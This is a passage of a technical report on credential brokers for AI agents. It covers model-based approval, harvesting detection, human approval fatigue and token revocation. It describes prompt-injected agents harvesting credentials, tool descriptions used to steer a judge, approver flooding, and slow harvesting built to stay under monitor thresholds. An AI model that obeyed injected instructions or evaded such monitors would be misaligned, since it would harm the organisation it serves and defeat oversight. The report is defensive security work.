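It has gaps, though. The clerk may paste a supplier's email, including its hidden instruction, into the prompt. When one agent calls another, the "original" prompt comes from the first agent, which an attacker may already be influencing. The judge also reads each tool's name and description, so whoever runs a malicious tool server can use them to write to the judge directly.

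None of this would protect the supplier's rival in the earlier example either. Reading October's invoices fits the clerk's task, and the matcher checks only which tool the agent requests, not whose invoice the agent will open.

The published tests show little about how serious these gaps are. El Helou and colleagues used honest task descriptions with random wrong tools, *Beyond OAuth* tested hostile calls, and Fleming and colleagues ran no tests. None of these studies tested hostile task descriptions, so a broker that relied on a model's approval would be relying on it in a situation they didn't examine.

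### Does ignoring the justification remove the risk?

Hartman requires the policy decision point to ignore the agent's justification, which clearly excludes Fleming and colleagues' design. His rule doesn't mention a user's prompt captured by a trusted proxy. But the prompt isn't among his permitted grounds for approval, so his broker couldn't use El Helou and colleagues' matcher unless the specification changed.

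In the threat model at the end of his draft, Hartman considers an agent that writes a justification designed to win approval. He lists the remaining risk as "None if implementations adhere to specification."

Ignoring the agent's justification is mostly right for automatic approvals, because the justification can't affect code that never reads it. But the agent also chooses the service, action, scope and lifetime, so an attacker who controls the agent controls those too. If the attacker can find a request that already satisfies the rules, they don't need a persuasive justification.

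The claim is wrong for requests that go to a person, because under the draft's own rules the approver sees the justification. A company that followed the specification exactly would show the attacker's text to the one person who can approve the request. The agent could deliberately ask for something slightly unusual, so that the broker refers the request to a human, and then give a convincing justification.

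Hartman's measures against careless approval include limiting how many requests an agent can make, occasionally sending test requests to check whether approvers are paying attention, and sending each request to the agent's owner, who should know what the agent normally does. These would help, but he rates the remaining risk as "none", which is hard to reconcile with his admission elsewhere in the same threat model that technical controls can't fully solve human factors.

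The justification may also affect decisions after approval. CB4A includes a monitor that looks for requests in which the agent's identity doesn't match the context of its task, and a warning from the monitoring system can lead the broker to revoke a token. Hartman doesn't specify where the monitor gets that context. The justification is the only description of the task in his envelope, so an agent that lied consistently might be less likely to trigger a warning.

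A better version would show the approver the clerk's original request or the task record from the workflow system. If the approver also needs the agent's explanation, the broker should label it as an unverified statement by the agent.

### NIST's case for predictable decisions

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one calls for deterministic access decisions. A decision is deterministic if the same request under the same circumstances always gets the same answer. The principles also separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try.

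Biometric Update reports that NIST considers delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions all necessary to stop a confused deputy, because "guardrails alone are insufficient."

A deterministic rule can be wrong, for example if an administrator forgets to restrict the month. But the administrator can find the mistake by testing the policy, correct it once, and know that no wording will bring it back. Testing a model on one wording gives only limited evidence about how it will respond to another, even if it always gives the same answer to the first.

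The better argument against letting a model approve requests is that an attacker would search for wording or tools that get a request wrongly approved. GPT-4o's 7% of wrong approvals might be tolerable if they were spread at random over harmless requests.

The drawback of NIST's position is that somebody has to write the rules, which brings back the quarterly review. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a system translates the user's instructions into structured permissions that a person can review before the agent starts. Ordinary code then makes every decision, so the model doesn't interpret individual requests, but this approach depends on someone checking the translation properly.

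### A model that can narrow access but never widen it

Another compromise leaves the rules in charge and adds the model as a second check. The broker first works out what its fixed rules allow. The model may then remove permissions that the task doesn't seem to need, or refer the request to a person, but it can't add anything:

issued scope = scope allowed by the rules ∩ scope the model considers necessary

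*Bounded Agents* (2026) provides the mathematics for combining limits in this way. It defines a scope as four sets: permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three sets can only shrink, as they do when one agent passes authority to another. The forbidden combinations use a union (∪), which keeps every item from both sets, so a combination forbidden in either scope stays forbidden. If S₁ comes from the rules and S₂ from the model, the result can never allow more than S₁ does.

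Under this design, an attacker gains little by fooling the model. If injected text makes it approve every request, the broker still issues only the credentials that the rules allow. A company whose rules were already adequate can therefore add the model without first proving that nobody can manipulate it.

The model can help with the quarterly review only if the rules already let the finance assistant read the ledger. Wider rules make the model more useful, but they also increase the company's losses when the model is wrong. Administrators may also start writing looser rules because they expect the model to catch mistakes, which would make the guarantee much weaker than it seems. A reviewed list of permissions for each kind of task would keep the outer limit tight. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens based on such lists, without inferring permissions from language.

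The model can also block legitimate work. At the error rates that El Helou and colleagues measured on ASTRA, it would wrongly refuse 1% of needed requests for one-tool tasks, which most companies could accept, but 43% for three-tool tasks. Sending those requests to a person instead would let the work continue, but that person would have to review many harmless requests. An attacker who couldn't gain access might still use injected text to make the model refuse everything.

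The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. El Helou and colleagues filter tools by the agent's existing permissions before comparing embeddings, so their matcher comes close to a narrowing step. But they tested the matcher alone and didn't measure how much it added to a good set of rules. *Progent*, by Shi and colleagues, also treats narrowing and widening differently, but a model wrote its initial policy, so the outer limit wasn't a fixed rule.

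*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, probably has the closest design. Each tool has a rule that allows it for the current request, allows it after the user approves, or never allows it. Ordinary code settles the simplest cases. For the rest, a model compares the details of the call with the rule's scope and answers "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch". A match alone doesn't grant access, because the call must still satisfy the rule. If the model fails to answer, the system treats the result as "uncertain", never as permission.

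The model in *MasDrift* receives the rule, the tool's public description and the details of the call. It can't change "never" to "allowed", but it decides whether a call falls within the scope. If the scope is "invoices relevant to the current order", a wrong decision could still let the agent read a rival's invoice. Only a limit that code can check, such as an order number, would prevent this.

A direct test would run the same tasks with the rules alone and then with the model added, and let an attacker alter some of the task descriptions. It would have to count both the attacks the model stopped and the useful work it blocked.

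Such a model is of little use for the invoice agent, because the agent's rules can already limit it to one order at a time. It is more useful for a finance assistant with broad permissions, at least on simple tasks. But a model that judges each request separately could still approve all 600 requests in the harvesting example, because each one seems to fit the clerk's task.

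## How can a run of requests reveal credential harvesting?

In the earlier harvesting example, the invoice agent requests invoices from 600 suppliers although it has only 40 orders to match. The simplest remedy is for the broker to keep a running total for each task and refuse access to a 41st invoice, which requires no statistics. The broker should count distinct invoices rather than requests, because an agent whose tokens expire after 60 seconds may need to request the same invoice twice.

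A running total works only if the task record includes a number to compare it with. If the clerk asks a finance assistant to find out why October's costs rose, nobody knows in advance how many invoices the assistant will need. A total for each task also misses harvesting split among several agents. In these cases, the broker has to compare the agent's recent requests with a baseline of its normal ones.

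### Eight signs of harvesting

Each of these signs can also have an innocent cause:

| Sign | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of requests | An attacker is collecting as much as possible before anyone reacts | The morning's work has started, or the agent is retrying after an outage | Broker's log |
| Requests for many different services | An attacker is looking for anything valuable | The clerk gave a general assistant a broad task | Broker's log |
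| A first request for a resource | An attacker is steering the agent away from its job | The company has a new supplier | Broker's log |
| Listing stored secrets, then reading them | An intruder doesn't know what the company has | A backup program is copying the vault | Vault's log |
| Repeated refusals | An attacker is testing what the rules allow | An administrator made a mistake in a policy | Broker's log |
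| Widening scope | An attacker is moving from one record to all of them, or from reading to writing | The task turned out to be bigger than it seemed | Broker's log |
| Credentials that the agent never uses | The agent is stockpiling them or passing them on | The agent changed its plan | Broker's and service's logs |
| Use from an unexpected place | Someone has stolen the credential | The company rerouted its network traffic | Service's log |

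Requests for new resources can easily cause false alarms. On the first of November, the invoice agent asks for November's invoices, which it has never requested before. If the baseline lists exact months, the broker will raise an alarm every month. The baseline should record "the current month" instead.

Refusals are weaker evidence of harvesting for an agent than for a fixed program, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route to its goal. Refusals from five different services are stronger evidence than five refusals of the same request, which could just be retries.

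An unused credential matters most if it lasts a long time. An agent that borrows ten long-lived keys and uses only one is more worrying than an agent that stockpiles 60-second tokens, which soon become useless.

Comparing the logs, as Hartman recommends, can reveal unused credentials. It can also reveal an agent that found a key in a configuration file and never requested anything from the broker.

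### Counting requests in ten-minute windows

The broker can detect bursts by counting each agent's requests in ten-minute windows and raising an alarm when the count is improbably high. The ten-minute figure is invented for this example.

Suppose an agent makes an average of 3 requests per window. The Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count, assuming that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k requests is:

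P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 3, adding up the probabilities for 14, 15, 16 and so on gives:

P(X ≥ 14) ≈ 0.0000034

That is about 3.4 in a million, so 14 looks like a very safe threshold. But a company with 1,000 agents has 144,000 windows to check each day, because each day contains 144 of them:

1,000 × 144 × 0.0000034 ≈ 0.49 false alarms a day

The company would get about one false alarm every two days, which one person could easily investigate.

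Real agents would do much worse, because their requests come in bursts. The invoice agent does most of its work in the morning, when the clerk gives it the list, and each order leads to several requests close together.

Suppose each agent averages 2 requests per window in nine windows out of ten and 12 in the tenth. The overall average is still 3, but in the busy windows the count reaches 14 about 32% of the time. With 14,400 busy windows a day, normal work would set off about 4,600 false alarms.

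Raising the threshold to 29 would reduce this to about one false alarm every three days, but an attacker could then have the agent make up to 28 requests in each window without raising an alarm.

Predicting the number of requests from the agent's work would be better. If the invoice agent needs one token to read each invoice and another to write each note, 40 orders should take about 80 tokens, and 80 orders about 160. A busy morning would then look normal, but 600 requests for 40 orders would stand out.

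### Catching slow harvesting

An attacker can also stay below the threshold. Suppose requests do follow the Poisson model, and the attacker has an agent make one extra request per window, which raises its average from 3 to 4. The test with a threshold of 14 then has only about a 1% chance of raising an alarm on any given day. On average, the first alarm would come after about three months, and by then the attacker would have about 13,000 extra credentials.

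A daily total reveals this attack much better because busy and quiet windows mostly cancel out over a day, while the attacker's requests add up. The agent normally averages 432 requests a day, and under the Poisson model, the chance of 530 or more in a day is about 3 in a million. The attacker's 144 extra requests raise the average to 576, so the total reaches 530 on about 97% of days.

If the attacker takes only 20 extra credentials a day, the daily total will almost never reach 530. The broker can detect this with a cumulative sum, which carries the excess from one day to the next:

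Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 442)

Here xₜ is the number of requests on day t, and 442 is the normal 432 plus an allowance of 10. On normal days, the sum tends to fall, but it can't go below zero. If an attacker makes 20 extra requests a day, the sum rises by about 10 a day on average. If the broker raises an alarm when the sum reaches 200, it will detect this attacker after about 20 days and 400 extra credentials. Across 1,000 agents, this threshold would cause roughly one false alarm every two months.

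This test also misses some harvesting, because an attacker who takes fewer than 10 extra credentials a day stays within the allowance. It also needs a stable daily average, which an agent with a heavy month-end doesn't have. Where tasks list their orders, comparing each invoice with those lists works better, since it reveals even one invoice that belongs to no order.

### When several agents share the work

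Hartman's threat model includes an attacker who controls several agents and combines credentials that look harmless on their own. He proposes countering this with cross-agent correlation, which means examining the requests of several agents together.

Suppose 20 agents each average 3 requests per window, and an attacker has each of them make two more. If the threshold for each agent is 14 requests, there is only about a 1.4% chance that at least one agent reaches it in a given window. But the group's average total rises from 60 to 100. A group threshold of 98 has about the same false-alarm probability as a threshold of 14 for one agent, and the group would reach it in about 59% of windows.

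This calculation assumes the broker already knows which 20 agents to group together. A company with 1,000 agents has more than 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20, and some of them will look suspicious by chance. The company therefore has to choose groups in advance, such as agents that work for the same clerk or request the same kind of record. The calculation also assumes the agents' workloads are independent, but the finance agents may all be busy at month-end.

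Counting would miss an attack that depends on the combination of credentials. For example, the invoice agent can read suppliers' bank details but can't send email, while a customer-service agent can send email but can't read bank details. An attacker who controls both could send the details out of the company with only one token from each. To detect this, the broker needs a list of dangerous combinations and some evidence that connects the two agents, such as a shared file.

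Hartman puts correlation in the most advanced of his three configurations but doesn't describe a method for it. The omission is understandable in an early draft, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to whoever builds the broker.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy with no legitimate use, so any attempt to obtain it raises an alarm. For example, the company might add an entry called "payroll-admin-backup" to its vault. The canary should give access to nothing, in case someone does get it.

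Hartman includes canaries in his minimum configuration, which has no baselines. This is a good choice because a canary works from its first day without any knowledge of an agent's normal behaviour. He also recommends detecting the use of canaries at the services. An alarm in the vault would miss a decoy key that an attacker copied from a configuration file, but the service would detect the key when the attacker tried to use it.

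A canary works only if the attacker comes across it. The payroll decoy wouldn't catch an agent that collects invoices from 600 suppliers, but a fake supplier might. Suppose the company has 2,000 suppliers on file, 5 of them fake, and the agent collects invoices from 600 at random. Each fake supplier has about a 70% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching the agent is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

With 10 fake suppliers, it would be about 97%. These numbers are also invented. An attacker who picked suppliers from a list of real orders would avoid every decoy. The finance department would also have to keep the fake suppliers out of its payments and reports.

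Canary credentials can still cause false alarms. A backup program may copy every secret in the vault, including the decoys, and an agent may try a decoy while looking for another way to finish its task. But an agent that requests payroll access while matching invoices needs attention even if no attacker is involved.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right about almost every request and still produce mostly false alarms, because harvesting is rare. In another invented example, a company's agents make 200,000 requests a day, 20 of them malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious requests, or 19 a day. The share of alarms that are true depends on its false-alarm rate, f:

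P(malicious | alarm) = (20 × 0.95) / (20 × 0.95 + 199,980 × f)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,000 | 19 | Under 1% |
| 0.1% | About 200 | 19 | About 9% |
| 0.01% | About 20 | 19 | About 49% |

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare an event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

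If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. Reducing false alarms would therefore raise this share much more than slightly improving the detection rate. Axelsson's site was also hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any rare attack.

He found no research on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. In the table, roughly half the warnings from the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% are false.

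An agent's broker may be in a better position than these calculations suggest. The 20 malicious requests could all come from one attack, and an investigator needs only one true alarm to find it. The broker can also group alarms by agent and task, so 50 alarms about one busy agent become a single case.

Several signs of credential harvesting together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, even if they aren't fully independent. Suppose an agent gets a refusal in 1 task out of 20, uses a new service in 1 out of 100, and lists stored secrets in 1 out of 500. If these events were independent, all three would occur in only one task out of a million. But an unfamiliar job could easily lead to all three, so they would occur together more often than that.

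*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found support for this approach in simulated data. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour raised far too many alarms alone, but became precise when the system gave rare events more weight, added them up for each identity, and shared the results between linked identities. The study covered people, devices and services in general, so its results may not carry over to agents' credential requests.

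### How long does it take to learn what is normal?

In 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute wrote guidance on this with three AWS security specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. They warn that models of human behaviour don't work for agents. For example, an older detector that is working correctly will flag a coding agent as abnormal for running many processes at once.

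Thirty days is a reasonable minimum, but it covers only about one month-end and may miss the end of a quarter. A finance agent could therefore set off alarms the first time it prepares a quarterly report. The company could label the baseline by task type so the broker doesn't compare a quarterly report with ordinary invoice matching.

The riskiest agents also must run for those 30 days without a finished baseline. Hartman lists this learning period as a remaining risk in new installations. If an attacker already controls the agent, the baseline may record harvesting as normal. Canaries and fixed limits are most useful during this time because they don't depend on the agent's history.

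A finished baseline also goes out of date when the company changes the agent's model or gives it new tools. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These would prevent many false alarms, but a patient attacker could exploit them by increasing the number of requests a little each week. Axelsson had already warned that an attacker could teach a detector to treat abuse as ordinary behaviour. The broker could reduce this risk by also comparing requests with an older baseline that changes only with a person's approval.

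An agent that runs for ten minutes can't build up 30 days of history. If the company starts a new copy for every task, the broker can keep one baseline for all copies with the same job and compare a new invoice agent with hundreds of earlier ones. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, does something similar for cloud accounts. AWS says it reports whether an action is unusual for the user who took it and whether it is unusual for everyone else in the same account.

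The broker needs a permanent name for the agent's job to group these copies. Hartman's suggested identity format for agents contains a user ID and a session ID but no such name. A baseline tied to the user ID would combine the clerk's invoice agent with every other agent that works for the clerk.

### What Microsoft's and Amazon's products detect

Microsoft Entra ID Protection monitors agents that have identities on Microsoft's platform. It builds a baseline for each agent and looks for departures from it. Microsoft lists six reasons for marking an agent as risky:

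- The agent tries to access resources it doesn't usually use.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to access something it has no permission to use.
- It signs in for a user whom Microsoft already considers risky.
- An administrator confirms that an attacker has compromised it.
- Its activity matches an attack pattern that Microsoft knows from other sources.

The first three closely match first-time resources, bursts and refusals in the table of signs. The fourth also helps a broker, because it links an agent's behaviour to the person it acts for.

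The product is less useful for stopping harvesting as it happens. All six detections are "offline", meaning Microsoft works them out after the agent has signed in, and Microsoft says they can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. In 48 hours, an agent with 60-second tokens could have used 2,880 of them one after another, and an agent that runs for only minutes would have stopped long before. Microsoft also labels its agent detections as a preview.

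A risk flag doesn't block the agent by itself. Microsoft explains that the company also needs an access policy that acts on the flag.

GuardDuty analyses calls to AWS's services rather than sign-ins to a company account. *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes an alert for unusual use of four operations that can reveal passwords, secrets or database tokens. Two of them read secrets from AWS's secrets vault, one at a time or in batches. A machine-learning model flags unusual calls based on who made them, where they came from and which operation they used.

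AWS's *Detect threats with Amazon GuardDuty* gives an example in which one program normally creates, lists and reads secrets using the same software library. A different user or program then starts reading secrets, including in batches, from outside the company's private network with a command-line tool. GuardDuty can report these calls as anomalous.

GuardDuty also has an alert for unusual calls that list or describe resources. AWS rates this alert low severity by default, while it rates the alert for unusual access to secrets medium. A company that wants to catch an identity that lists resources and then reads secrets should therefore keep the low-severity alerts and check whether the same identity later triggers the secrets alert.

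Another group of alerts covers credentials used in unexpected places. AWS issues temporary credentials to programs running on its servers, and GuardDuty reports when someone uses them from another customer's account or from outside AWS. These alerts usually have high severity, but legitimate calls can also trigger them, for example when a company routes its internet traffic through its own office or a shared network hub.

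If the activity continues, GuardDuty classifies it as normal and stops reporting that source. This spares the company repeated alerts about its own network, but GuardDuty could also stop reporting a thief's activity if nobody investigates the first alert.

A broker could also hide harvesting from GuardDuty. In CB4A, only the credential delivery point can read the vault, so an alert about unusual access to secrets would identify the broker, not the agent that made the request. The company needs the broker's own log to find out which agent is harvesting. GuardDuty could still help detect an attacker who had taken over the delivery point or bypassed it.

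Security teams often describe these attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists techniques such as stealing credentials from cloud secret stores and using valid cloud accounts. MITRE ATLAS, a related catalogue for attacks on AI systems, covers harvesting credentials through an agent's tools. Both give investigators a common vocabulary, but a company still has to set its own detection thresholds.

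### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have published detection or false-alarm rates for harvesting in agents' credential requests. Microsoft's and AWS's documentation doesn't give them for these products either. The closest evidence comes from research on cloud accounts and on other kinds of agent behaviour.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 6.7% for a system that scores access to AWS. Travelling employees caused about 38% of the false alarms, and administrators working after hours caused about 21%. Another 31% came from automated programs that build and install software. These programs make calls much faster than a person does, which can look like data theft.

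The researchers let employees announce their trips, scheduled maintenance periods in advance, and scored automated programs separately from people. These changes reduced the false-alarm rate to 4.1%. At that rate, the hypothetical company with 200,000 requests a day would still get about 8,200 false alarms a day. The separate scoring is probably the most relevant improvement for agents, which, like those programs, can make calls much faster than people.

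*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives an anomaly score to each event in real logs of AWS activity at the security company CrowdStrike. The model adapts as the organization changes, without regular retraining. But the evaluation covered only events the model had flagged, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how many attacks it missed.

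The industry study *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a detector for abnormal programs that used security experts' own definition of "abnormal". The experts still found that most of its alerts were false positives, often after an expensive investigation. The researchers then began combining anomaly detection with rules based on what the experts knew about each service. A broker could similarly check an unusual request against the task record before raising an alarm.

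*TraceAegis* (2025) is more relevant to agents. It examines the tools an agent uses, their inputs and outputs, and the order of the calls, then labels the whole sequence normal or abnormal. It collects this information at a gateway and doesn't need the agent's prompts or private reasoning. A broker that proxies every call could collect the same information. But a method for finding abnormal tool use may be worse at finding credential harvesting.

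Better statistics can't always separate harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, because the two can look identical. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which studies unapproved agents on company computers, compared an agent with an ordinary script that behaved identically. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that used only behaviour had to flag both or neither.

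If the clerk asks the invoice agent to review the prices of 600 suppliers, the agent's requests could look exactly like those in the harvesting example. The broker can tell the two apart only by checking what the clerk asked for.

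## What should the broker do when a check fails or is in doubt?

When the invoice agent asks for invoices from 600 suppliers, the broker may not know whether the clerk wants a price review or an attacker is harvesting. It has several options between issuing everything and shutting the agent down. From mildest to most severe, it can:

1. issue a token with a narrower scope or a shorter lifetime
2. delay the request
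3. demand fresh attestation
4. ask a person
5. refuse the request
6. revoke the tokens the agent already has
7. suspend the agent, so that it can't get any more

The right response depends on which check failed. If a request exceeds what the rules allow, the broker can issue only the allowed part. If the signature is invalid, the broker can't safely grant anything, because it can't verify who sent the request. Most alarms about an unusual number of requests are false, so the broker should start with a response it can easily undo.

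A delay is often enough at first. If the broker makes the agent wait 30 seconds for each token, collecting 600 tokens takes five hours, which gives someone time to investigate. The delay works only if the agent can't send all its requests at once.

Fresh attestation helps if someone may have stolen a key or replaced the program, but not against a hidden instruction in an invoice.

For the invoice agent, the company could use these responses:

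| What the broker finds | What it does with the request | What it does about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's certificate has expired | Demands fresh attestation | Nothing, unless attestation fails |
| The signature is invalid | Refuses | Alerts the security team but lets the real agent keep working |
| The clerk's login token has expired | Refuses until the clerk logs in again | Nothing |
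| The agent wants every invoice since 2019 | Issues a token for October's invoices | Nothing |
| The agent wants September's invoices | Asks the finance manager | Lets its other work continue |
| The agent wants payroll records | Refuses | Pauses the task if the agent keeps asking |
| The agent has requested far more tokens than its orders require | Delays, then asks the clerk whether the task has changed | Pauses the task if the clerk says no |
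| Someone uses the agent's token from an unknown network | Revokes the token | Demands fresh attestation |
| The agent requests a canary credential | Refuses | Revokes its tokens and suspends it |

The broker should suspend an agent only for something it can trace to that agent. An invalid signature shouldn't lead to a suspension, because an impostor could then shut down the real invoice agent by sending envelopes with invalid signatures in its name.

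### CB4A's three approval tiers

Hartman sorts requests in CB4A into three tiers:

| Tier | Which requests | How approval works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, permitted in advance and normal for the agent | Automatic |
| 2 | Moderate-risk or unusual for the agent | A person gets a notification and decides |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrator-level | A person decides while the agent waits, and confirms with a passkey or security key |

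The 10-millisecond limit for automatic approval is Hartman's design figure, not a measurement. In the second tier, the approver has five minutes by default to respond, after which the broker refuses the request. Refusing is sensible because an attacker then gains nothing by sending a request while the approver is asleep. But a finance manager in a meeting would also miss the deadline, and the agent would have to ask again.

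Hartman prefers sending requests to the agent's owner rather than to a general queue, but he also lists other routes, such as sending billing requests to the finance team, passing a request to a manager after a timeout, and using an on-call rota at night. He doesn't explain how this timeout fits with the one that triggers a refusal. A company could give the owner three minutes to respond and a backup the remaining two.

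The finance department owns both the invoice agent and the data. If the sales team's agent requested invoices, the finance department would probably be the better judge, since it would bear the loss.

### How carefully do people approve requests?

NIST warned in August 2026 that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue. It compared this to attacks that send someone login prompts until they accept one. When agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, and their approval no longer shows that anyone took responsibility.

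The best figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

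The testers might have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, since nothing they valued was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a finance manager who approves dozens of requests a day is unlikely to do much better without help.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to read the plans, though some may reject a plan because they dislike it. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" before the agent starts.

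Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. That group saw about 11 prompts on average, while people who were asked about every action saw 18.

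The group with rules still let through about 60% of the excessive actions, about 20 percentage points more than the people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. An administrator should therefore block the invoice agent from payroll in advance and leave only real exceptions, such as September's invoices, for a person to decide.

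Too many prompts may also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, automatic approval was part of the problem.

### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens with a case much like the invoice agent's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient, and nothing about the request itself looks wrong.

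Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from this and other scenarios, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
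| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped too, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Volunteers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests they saw were unsafe. An approver who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert.

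When an agent requests September's invoices, the finance manager should see a screen with the clerk's instruction, the exact scope of the request and what the agent has already read. The broker should generate this screen itself.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested whether it matters who writes the approval screen, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when trusted software displayed the exact action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted screen, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text. These results may not apply to human approvers.

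The broker must also issue the token for exactly the request that the person approved. In four of the eight approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test, someone could change the action after approval. The broker can prevent this by storing the request before it asks the person for approval and ignoring any details the agent sends afterwards.

### Do limits, pauses and test requests help?

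Besides request limits and test requests, Hartman suggests pauses after several approvals in a row.

Limiting an agent's requests makes it harder to flood an approver, but doesn't prevent it. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded an approver with requests always succeeded when there were no limits. When they allowed one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The simulated approver's error rates were assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that an attacker needs only one careless approval. They could measure flooding in seven agent frameworks, and none of them limited it.

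In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but it shows why "if in doubt, ask a person" can be a bad rule for a busy broker.

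A pause may interrupt the habit of clicking "allow", but Hartman doesn't specify how long it should last or how many approvals should trigger it. It would also delay legitimate work at month-end, and a patient attacker could wait it out.

Test requests are more useful because they measure whether the approver is paying attention. Hartman suggests harmless requests made to look suspicious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, which is closer to the real problem. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this. It changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

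A few tests could reveal a lot about an approver, because one who catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests has about a 2% chance (0.136 × 0.136) of catching two in a row. But each test adds to the approver's workload, and someone who expects tests may dismiss a real attack as another test.

### Why a token can outlive its revocation

If the invoice database checks the token with the broker on every call, revocation takes effect at the next call. Many services instead check the token's signature and expiry time themselves. This is faster, but the service can't detect a revocation until it receives a notice. Cached decisions and network failures may add further delay. Hartman accepts that some delay will always remain when an agent uses its token directly with such a service.

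The broker should block the agent's new requests before revoking its existing tokens, or the agent could immediately get new ones. The broker has to keep this block in its own records, because the agent's certificate may remain valid for up to an hour.

A 60-second token stops working within a minute even if the service never receives the revocation, but an agent that reads 100 invoices a second could copy 6,000 of them in that time.

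For longer-lived access, the broker could use the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for one system to notify another of a security event. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard for session changes. Previously, services that relied on another system's login had no standard way to learn of a problem after login, even though sessions could last for weeks.

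Suppose the clerk cancels the task while the invoice agent still has a one-hour token for the freight company's delivery records. The broker sends the freight company a signed message that the session has ended. The freight company checks the signature, finds the matching token and stops accepting it. CAEP covers ["human or robotic users"] in principle, so it can be used for agents.

 The phrase is the OpenID Foundation's own.

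Both companies have to support the framework, and the freight company still decides how to respond to the message. Products may also differ in which messages they handle. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements to reduce these differences, but it isn't final. In September 2026, the working group decided to revise it and restart the reviews, which take 75 days in total.

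Such a message might save only a few seconds with a 60-second token, but it could save most of an hour with the freight company's token.

### What very short lifetimes cost
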